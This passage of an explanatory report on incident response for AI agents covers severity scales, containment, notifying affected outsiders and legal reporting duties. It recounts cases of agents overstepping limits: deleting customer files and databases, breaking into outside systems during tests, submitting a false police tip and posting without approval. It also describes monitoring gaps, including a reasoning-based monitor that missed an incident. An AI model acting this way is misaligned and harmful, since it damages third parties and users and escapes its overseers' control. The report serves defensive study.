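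External rules have similar gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a later case in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case didn't fit cleanly into either category.

A single incident owner closes much of this gap. The owner keeps the list of unanswered questions, can call in anyone who might answer them, and remains responsible until the case is closed, even after handing a question to the security team. They don't have to be an expert in all four fields or do most of the work.

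This only works if somebody opens a case. If the observation in May had gone into a shared incident register, the July responders could have found it by searching for the affected service. The threshold for opening a case should therefore be low, even if most cases turn out to be harmless. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag suspected model misbehaviour for review. Employees who think an incident should become public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

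### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI announced its revised response on 26 August. It added a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with four main parts:

- severity-based triggers that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what happens next
- a standard route for sorting and escalating alerts, whether they come from software or employees
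- a clearer list of the teams that must join a response
- explicit authority to pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notification of affected parties and approve restoration

The most concrete change is a time limit. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the tests in May and July continued because nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

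OpenAI was still developing the severity triggers in August, and the published version doesn't say which job carries which authority. A vendor writing its own plan should be more specific, because people who are unsure whether they may switch something off tend to wait for a manager. One reasonable division is:

| Decision | Who can make it | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a session or a feature | Anyone on call | The owner reviews the pause within an hour |
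| Isolate a system or withdraw a model | The incident owner | A senior manager can reverse it in writing |
| Notify users and outsiders | The incident owner | Lawyers can comment within a fixed time |
| Restore the service | The owner and a second engineer | Both sign the test results |

Pausing is deliberately easier than restoring because an unnecessary pause wastes some time, whereas a premature restart can repeat the harm, as OpenAI found after 5 July. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith and requires managers to escalate those concerns promptly. The same protection should cover an owner who pauses a profitable product because of a false alarm, so that they are not blamed for it.

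### What the existing guidance offers

Vendors can build on existing general guides to incident response, the best known of which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition divided incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. The current edition is Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. It ties response to all six functions of NIST's wider cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover (NIST, 2025).

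A vendor should therefore start organising its response long before an alert. Choosing an owner, knowing which systems an agent can reach and limiting its permissions all belong to the first three functions. But the guide doesn't include detailed instructions for engineers handling an incident. Industrial Cyber's *NIST releases SP 800-61r3 draft on cybersecurity incident response recommendations* explains that the draft omits them because they change often and vary too much between technologies and organisations.

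The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives more specific advice in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The *AI Incident Response Playbook* from RockCyber, a security consultancy, says that the framework keeps NIST's life cycle but adapts each phase to AI. Responders traditionally isolate a machine, study its logs, patch the weakness and restore from a backup. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot through conversation, or plants false information in an agent's memory, may leave none of the traces responders look for.

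The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents by autonomy, from assistants under human direction to agents that need no supervision. An agent's autonomy should affect how fast a vendor responds. An agent that waits for approval before each important step can often be left running until a human has read the report, but one that works unattended overnight may need to be stopped first.

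Both guides come from cybersecurity and differ mainly in how specific they are. The AI threats that RockCyber lists are all attacks, but no attacker was involved in the loss of Crane's database or Baude's lecture notes. For accidents like these, a vendor has to add steps that a security plan may lack, particularly helping a user who has just lost something and testing whether the model would do the same again.

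### From ticket to post-mortem

**Intake** should bring reports from every channel into one queue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, employees, regulators and the press. For tickets to reveal incidents, the form should ask for the session identifier, whether the agent is still running, and whether it deleted, bought, sent or published anything the user didn't want. If the user answers yes to either question, the ticket should skip the support bot and go to a person.

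**Triage** can take a few minutes, because the employee has to judge the consequences and not the cause.

**Containment** should use the narrowest measure that will certainly stop the harm. The vendor might end one session, disable one tool, block one software version or withdraw a whole model. It often can't cancel a token that belongs to the customer, so it has to tell the customer to cancel it. The vendor also needs an up-to-date list of what is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the affected family of models, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July.

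A 30-minute limit is far too long for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI has since built a faster switch for research systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the switch can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

**Log preservation** has to start alongside containment and before any repair. When OpenAI rebuilt its crashed service in July, it cleared the messages agents had left there. Some evidence evidently survived, since OpenAI later dated some of those messages, but the rebuild removed the clearest sign of what had been happening. Responders were more careful on 20 July and preserved the files that agents had stored with an outside service before removing them. Those files helped OpenAI and Hugging Face establish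 that they were probably investigating the same incident.

**A person should contact the user**, by telephone if the loss is serious. The user may know things the logs don't show, such as whether the backup works, and may be about to make the loss worse by installing recovery software. On the first call, the vendor should explain what to stop doing, what it has preserved and when the next update will come. It shouldn't ask the user to accept a credit on that call. If the agent has harmed people outside the company, the owner also has to decide whom to tell, as Anthropic's 2026 incidents illustrate.

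**Cause analysis** should answer three questions: why the agent took the action, why the surrounding software allowed it, and why nobody noticed sooner. Engineers can investigate the first by copying the session up to just before the harmful command and letting the model continue many times with simulated tools. If the model deletes the folder in 30 of 100 runs, it has a strong tendency to make that mistake in that situation. If it never does, the engineers should check whether the copy left out something, such as an unusual folder name or a faulty tool. Comparing the case with other complaints, as the Codex team did, can show whether the fault is more widespread.

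**Repair** usually takes two steps. A vendor can release a software block within hours, but changing the model's tendencies through training may take weeks. If the vendor holds back the block until the training is done, users stay exposed to the failure.

**A regression test** then checks that the fault is gone. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during the same security evaluation. That rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is encouraging for ChatGPT's customers, but it also shows that results in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another. If an agent deleted files in full-access mode, the vendor should test the repair in that mode.

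A vendor should restore a feature only after it meets a written condition that somebody can check, such as no wrong deletions in 500 replays and a working block on the command. After the July incident, OpenAI began approving research work one workload at a time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing for structured safety documentation before any frontier model continues reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. That would be excessive for a file clean-up feature, but a vendor can still ask for a page of test results before switching it back on.

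The post-mortem needs an author and a deadline. OpenAI still hasn't published the one it promised for Codex. Under its September procedure, OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which often involve third parties, take longer. It isn't clear whether the procedure covers files deleted on a customer's computer, but a fixed deadline would suit those cases well. The affected user should receive the findings before the public does.

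### Severity levels and Meta's Sev 1

Severity levels have to be simple enough for a tired support employee to assign. The table below is an illustration that no vendor or standards body has adopted.

| Level | Harm | Reversibility | Spread | Continuing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Annoyance or a small cost | The user can undo it in minutes | One user | The cause is known and blocked |
| 3 | Lost work or a moderate sum | Recoverable with effort | A few users | A temporary block is in place |
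| 2 | Serious loss, or exposure of private data | Only partly recoverable | Many users, or one outside organisation | The fault could recur at any time |
| 1 | Injury, or severe loss to many people | Permanent | Users in general, or several outside organisations | The agent is still causing harm |

The employee sets the starting level according to the harm, then raises it by one level if any other column indicates a higher level. If an answer is unknown, the employee assumes the worse one. The increase is limited to one level so that an executive isn't woken for a permanent but trivial mistake, such as a lost email label.

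Fowler's grocery case would start at Level 4 and rise to Level 3, because OpenAI knew that Operator sometimes skipped confirmations for other users too. The deletion of Baude's notes would start at Level 3 and rise to Level 2, because the notes were recoverable only by luck. The PocketOS deletion would start at Level 2 and rise to Level 1, because it also affected several rental businesses.

A vendor could require that every Level 1 failure be assigned an owner within 15 minutes and every Level 2 failure within an hour, day or night. Level 3 failures can wait until later the same working day, and Level 4 failures can wait two working days, provided somebody counts them.

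Meta, for example, graded one AI agent failure Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. The Information reported in March 2026 that an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and another engineer had asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and the employee followed it. For about two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

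The agent exceeded its authority only by posting a message, and a person made the damaging change. A company that asked only which of them caused the exposure could have classified the incident as bad advice or human error. Meta's high grade makes more sense if the company considered the consequences. Under the table above, exposing private data would make the incident at least Level 2, which is the second-highest level, as Meta's grade was.

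Customers can misread severity numbers, because "1" is the highest level on one scale and the second level on another. When a vendor tells a customer that a case is "Sev 1", it should also say what that means and how quickly somebody will respond.

### One ticket, hour by hour

Everything in this example is invented. A small architecture firm uses an agent to tidy the files it exports from a drawing program.

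- **Friday 16:40.** The firm's owner writes: "Your agent was clearing old exports and our whole Projects folder has gone. We do have a backup." He doesn't know whether the agent is still running. The ticket system sends him a case number and instructions for stopping it, and suspends deletion of the session's logs.
- **16:55.** A support employee grades the case Level 3 because of the backup and passes it to the engineer on call.
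- **17:10.** The engineer becomes the incident owner. She raises the case to Level 2, because nobody knows whether other customers are at risk, and ends the session from the vendor's side. A sub-agent had still been deleting files.
- **17:25.** She phones the customer. While they talk, he discovers that his backup stopped working in September. She asks him to shut down the computer and promises an update at 20:00, even if there is nothing new.
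- **18:30.** The logs show that the agent meant to empty the exports folder. A software version released on Thursday had given it the path of the folder above. The customer was using the default permissions.
- **19:15.** A search finds the same wrong path in 11 other sessions, and files disappeared in three of them. The owner switches off the clean-up feature for everyone using that version, about 4,000 customers.
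- **20:00.** She explains the cause to the customer, says that the fault was the vendor's, and offers to pay a recovery firm. Support staff contact the other three customers, one of whom hadn't noticed the loss.
- **Saturday 11:00.** Engineers correct the path and make the software refuse to delete anything outside the exports folder. They replay the moment before the deletion 200 times with each version. The old one deletes the wrong folder 61 times and the new one never does.
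- **Monday 10:00.** A second engineer checks the results and agrees to restore the feature, first for one customer in 20.

The first grade was wrong, but the mistake caused a delay of only 15 minutes because the support employee still passed the case on. If the employee had told the customer to restore his backup and closed the ticket, the sub-agent would have carried on, and the other customers would not have found out until they looked for their files.

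The vendor's job was easier in this example because the logs still existed and a single software change explained everything. If the customer had been on zero retention, the owner would have spent the first evening helping him find his own records. If the fault had come only from the model, she might have had to keep the feature off for weeks.

### What this costs

False alarms are the most predictable problem. If a vendor's monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. If it also catches that day's one real incident, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Spending 30 minutes on each false alarm would take 50 hours of staff time a day, and staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms are likely to pay too little attention to a real one.

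OpenAI limits this problem by reserving round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts. A vendor can also group alerts that share a cause and measure how often each kind is real. It shouldn't simply raise the threshold until the noise stops, since the activity in May apparently didn't look serious either.

Pausing is expensive too. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned training run on hold, and that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI bore those costs itself, but a vendor that pauses a product also interrupts customers whose agents were working properly. A firm that relies on an agent to answer its customers could lose business over a weekend. People are more willing to act early when they can turn off a single feature, as in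 the invented ticket.

Staff privacy receives less attention. Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, with software that examines what those employees ask and what their agents do. An investigation may show that a particular engineer approved a bad command or missed a warning. If staff expect to be punished for this, they will report less and may move sensitive work to tools that nobody monitors. The vendor should record who opens a session log and why, keep incident records out of performance reviews except for deliberate wrongdoing, and identify people by job instead of name in the post-mortem.

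Lawyers often have good reasons to discourage a frank account. Injured customers can use an admission in court, and US law protects confidential legal advice better than an ordinary engineering document. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Many companies arrange investigations this way to try to keep the findings confidential, but it doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the firm's work.

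After a ruling like that, a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write down the conclusions. This protects the company in one lawsuit but makes the next incident more likely, because engineers who join later have no report to learn from.

OpenAI published far more than most vendors have, but its disclosure shows signs of caution. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". Forlini notes that the report also leaves out the instructions the researchers gave the agents. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour independently, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the decisions made in late May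 and on 5 July.

A vendor can protect its legal advice without hiding what happened. Legal privilege in the US covers confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, such as which command ran and when an engineer noticed. US federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to delay a repair. Engineers can write a factual account of the timeline, cause and repairs for the affected user and the public, while the lawyers assess liability in a separate document.

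## Anthropic in 2026 and the duty to tell people outside the company

A customer who loses files to an agent at least knows whose agent it was, but an affected third party may not know that anything happened and depends on the vendor to notice the harm and get in touch.

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published several reports admitting that Claude models had acted on real outside systems during tests. The reports give unusually exact dates for when the company found each problem and when it told the people affected.

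### The July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the sequence, and the company's later reports add the January incident:

- **January 2026:** A model in a test got into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic didn't find out until August.
- **April:** The earliest of the three incidents in the July report took place.
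- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.
- **23 July:** Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- **24 July:** It identified three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.
- **27 July:** It notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.
- **30 July:** It published its findings.

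Anthropic sent notices three days after finding the incidents, which is quick, especially since two of those days were a weekend. However, an organisation whose passwords leaked in April could have kept using them for three months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the activity, and was still trying to reach the third.

The number of organisations also understates how many outsiders were involved. In one incident, a model put a harmful file on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The file stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Only one of those systems belonged to one of the three organisations counted. Anthropic told PyPI's team and gave it identifiers to search for, which is sensible when a vendor can't work out by itself who else was exposed.

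Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody noticed sooner. The company was monitoring its staff's coding agents, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. The biggest gap was in tests run by outside partners. Anthropic has since added software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked partners to monitor their tests continuously. Its published list of practices for partners doesn't cover who should tell an outside organisation if something goes wrong.

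### What the first search missed

In August, while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, Anthropic found a batch that its July search had missed. The records came from tests that had also had internet access, and one of those tests contained the January incident. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model changed account settings and read one person's private information. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties, but it isn't clear whether that includes this person.

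The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. A wider search later covered about 481 million records in two stages. Software first picked out 9.2 million records, about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

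This is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four known cases is a weak test. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also found that a type of monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning would have missed one of the incidents, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A search for harm to outsiders should therefore begin by checking which systems the agent contacted and what it sent them, as this one did.

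A vendor also finds only the kind of harm it looks for. On 9 September, Anthropic reported no further incidents as serious as the four break-ins. Less than three weeks later, it found a much simpler case that had been in its records since July.

### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

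In the test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the tip among four kinds of unintended action. Some cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

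The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) mentions only a delay in reporting, which wrongly suggests that Anthropic knew all along. The company took 72 days to find the tip, which better monitoring would have shortened. It then took about nine more days to tell the police, and a faster decision would have reduced that delay.

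The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Both dates may be right, because the two sides met on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police it planned to publish on 9 October, so they had about two days to prepare.

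The nine-day delay is hard to justify. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Anthropic stopped the test on 28 September, the day it found the tip. By then it knew enough to tell the police that the tip was false and when it had arrived. The technical review may have been necessary to explain the model's behaviour or to find other affected agencies, but the police could have discarded the tip without it.

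Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because a spam filter caught the message. If an officer had read it in July, the police could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic also kept running other kinds of tests while it tightened its cybersecurity tests. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, after the company had disclosed the break-ins. The department processed none of them.

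*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders even from failures that nobody detects, but it makes the tests less realistic. It also doesn't cover every case in the October report, because one arose during a researcher's own statistics project.

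### Casar's questions

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the July incidents. The company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He set a deadline of 15 September.

He argued that the reply gave no reason to think Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His point is hard to dispute, because Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

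Anthropic's public reports answer some of his questions, although they weren't addressed to him:

| Casar's question | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Were the three incidents the only ones? | No, it reported a fourth a week after his second letter |
| What do the logs show? | One transcript, plus summaries of the others |
| Would the safeguards on released models have stopped the incidents? | One set would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two |
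| Did anyone notice odd activity before 23 July? | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests had internet access |
| How often have models used inside the company acted outside their limits in the past year? | Examples, but no total |
| When must staff tell leaders, affected parties and the government? | A promise of clear criteria for publishing reports, but no rule for notifying victims |

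Anthropic had a good reason not to publish every log. It said releasing more transcripts could harm the affected organisations, and a record of a break-in may well contain the victim's passwords and customer data. But this reason doesn't apply to the last question in the table, because a company can publish its deadline for notifying outsiders without revealing anything about a victim.

Anthropic says only that it found the missed records in August, so it isn't clear whether it had found the January incident when it replied to Casar on 24 August. If it had, the reply was the obvious place to correct the number.

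### The party that caused the harm has the evidence

When an agent uses another organisation's system, that organisation may see an ordinary request from an unfamiliar address. The vendor's activity log can show that an agent sent the request, and why. The law firm Lowenstein points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the incident held the main record but checked it only after an outside event.

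Lowenstein goes too far in saying that the victims in both cases failed to identify the activity. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did, so it could protect itself even without knowing whose agents were responsible.

The Philadelphia police had even less information. The form contained a plausible sentence and no contact details, and a person could easily have written the same thing. Better record-keeping would not have shown the department that an AI model had written it during a test.

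A vendor that controls the log can also decide how serious the incident was. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims. The victims couldn't have challenged the July account, because they didn't have the transcripts.

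An independent investigator can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to records from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. This goes further than OpenAI did when it asked its reviewers to look at a single week. Anthropic still chose its own investigator, so it matters whether METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes.

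When another organisation tests a company's model, it is less obvious who should notify the people affected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test, and Anthropic made the model. The simplest rule is that whoever first confirms the harm tells the victim at once, and the parties settle responsibility afterwards.

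Telling outsiders about a failure is harder in ordinary use than in testing, because the vendor may owe its customer confidentiality. If a customer's agent sends false information to a stranger, the vendor should tell the customer and ask them to notify the stranger by a fixed date. If the customer doesn't, the vendor could send a warning that leaves out the customer's name. If the vendor retains no data, it may know nothing about the incident, so the duty falls almost entirely on the customer.

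Organisations can ask for contracts that require suppliers to notify them of incidents. Lowenstein suggests that they check whether their suppliers must report incidents that start in the supplier's systems and spread to theirs. Contract terms won't help a police force or a small website that has no contract with any AI company, so AI companies should give outsiders a reporting form that doesn't require an account, and search their logs when somebody supplies a time and an address.

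### What a notice should contain

The recipient of a notice needs to find the activity in its own records, stop any continuing harm and decide whom else to tell. It may owe its own customers a warning about exposed data, and it can't give one until it knows about the exposure. All the details in this example are invented:

> **Subject: Our AI agent accessed your booking system on 3 November**
>
> Example AI tests AI agents. On 3 November 2026, between 09:12 and 09:47 UTC, one of our agents entered your booking system without authorisation. We confirmed this today, 5 November, and have stopped the test.
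>
> **What it touched:** The agent read 212 customer records and changed one setting on the account named "reports". We have found no deletions so far, but please check.
>
> **What to search for:** Please look for requests from 203.0.113.24 and any activity by "reports" in that period.
>
> **What to reset:** We recommend changing the password for "reports", revoking its tokens and turning its email alerts back on.
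>
> **What we hold:** Our log contains copies of the 212 records. Two investigators can open it. We will keep it until you tell us your investigation is over.
>
> **Next update:** We don't know whether the agent used the account on other days. We will update you by 18:00 UTC on 7 November, even if we have found nothing new.
>
> **Contact:** The incident owner is Ana Example. Please call the number on our website's security page and quote EXAMPLE-209.

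The section on what data the vendor holds is easy to forget. An agent's log normally includes whatever the agent read, so a vendor that investigates a break-in has a copy of the victim's data and may pass it to outside reviewers. The victim should know where the copies are and who can see them.

The vendor should also offer the relevant lines of its own log, because the victim may no longer have theirs. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later. An organisation that keeps access logs for 90 days would have had no logs from the incident by then, and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

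A message from a stranger about a break-in looks a lot like a scam, so the notice should contain no links or password requests, and the recipient should be able to check it by calling a number published on the vendor's website. Telephoning is also worthwhile because an email could end up in the spam folder, as the Philadelphia tip did.

Simple cases need much less. There was nothing to reset after the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic could have given them the text of the tip, the time of submission and the page it concerned, and asked them to mark it as false.

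### Early notice and complete notice

Anthropic sent the first notices in July and published the results of its wider search 44 days later, on 9 September. If it had waited for a complete account before notifying the victims, they could have spent those 44 days using passwords that a model had already copied.

Early notice also had a drawback, because the first report was incomplete. The July report said that one model had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. The September report added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have told the organisation about the deletions earlier in private, but anyone relying on the July report would have had no reason to check for missing records.

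Notices can also be wrong, and a small organisation could spend days looking for a break-in that never happened and pay a consultant to help. So a person should confirm from the log that an agent acted on a particular outside system before anyone contacts the system's owner. This check took Anthropic about a day in July.

After that, a vendor can reasonably aim to send the facts within 24 hours and the explanation when it is ready. Most of what Anthropic had to retract in September concerned what its models believed, which the victims didn't need to know to change a password. A first notice should leave out motives and severity, list the facts that might change, and give the date of the next update.

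A company can usually delay its public account until the victims have secured their systems, but not indefinitely. According to a September report in The Verge, which Bot Mutiny cites, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google didn't disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Anthropic published its account in July while it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations affected in its own case, and withheld all their names. That was a fair compromise, because the report could prompt other AI companies to search their own records without pointing attackers to a victim that didn't yet know it was exposed.

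A public report that names nobody can't replace direct notice, because readers can't tell whether it concerns them. If an organisation doesn't answer, the vendor can ask the organisation's web host or the national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on.

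## Reports to governments and public incident databases

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but no AI law appears to have required it to. The European Union and California have laws on reporting AI incidents, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly cover catastrophes, very capable models and sensitive uses such as hiring, so most of the incidents described so far don't meet their reporting thresholds. A business whose agent deletes customer records is more likely to have to report it under data protection law.

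### Who must report, and how fast

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. High-risk is a legal category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety parts of some machines, but it doesn't normally include a general coding or shopping agent.

The provider must report any "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as one where the system led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the table below. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally allows 15 days, and a provider that doesn't yet know everything can send an incomplete report first. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes. Such a rule would delay repairs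 like OpenAI's July rebuild, which cleared the messages its agents had left.

A company that uses a high-risk system and discovers a serious incident must tell the provider. If the company can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, which could happen often if the company's only contact is a support bot.

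It is hard to say when Article 73 begins to have practical effect. Pustozerova and colleagues give its start date as 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. However, section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so probably nobody has a practical duty under Article 73 until those rules apply. A cautious provider of recruitment software might still prefer to report now. The Commission's guidance doesn't settle much yet. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft for consultation that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious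 AI incidents* (2025).

Article 55 matters more for the companies in these cases. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, however customers use the models. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

The deadline for the first report comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The deadline is counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with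 a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users about any direct reporting channels. Their reports should include related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. This requirement is useful, but it applies only after a serious incident.

California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

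- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

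A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain actions by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same four categories, following an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its deadline is much shorter, with the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) giving developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has.

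The table also includes the GDPR's rule on breaches of personal data.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 August 2026 on paper; high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
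| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
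| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data, to a data protection authority | Destruction, loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |

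In the EU, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office. If Codex were part of a high-risk system, OpenAI would therefore report to that office, while a company that built a similar product on another company's model would report to a national authority.

### Three events against the definitions

We assume here that each of these events happened where the law applies. The answers are interpretations, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on similar events.

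| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's live database | No, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system | Uncertain | No, in almost any realistic case |
| An agent buys $31 of groceries without permission | No | No | No |
| An agent sends the police a false tip, which a spam filter catches | No | Probably not | No |
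| The same tip leads to someone's serious injury | Only if the system is high-risk | Probably | Uncertain |

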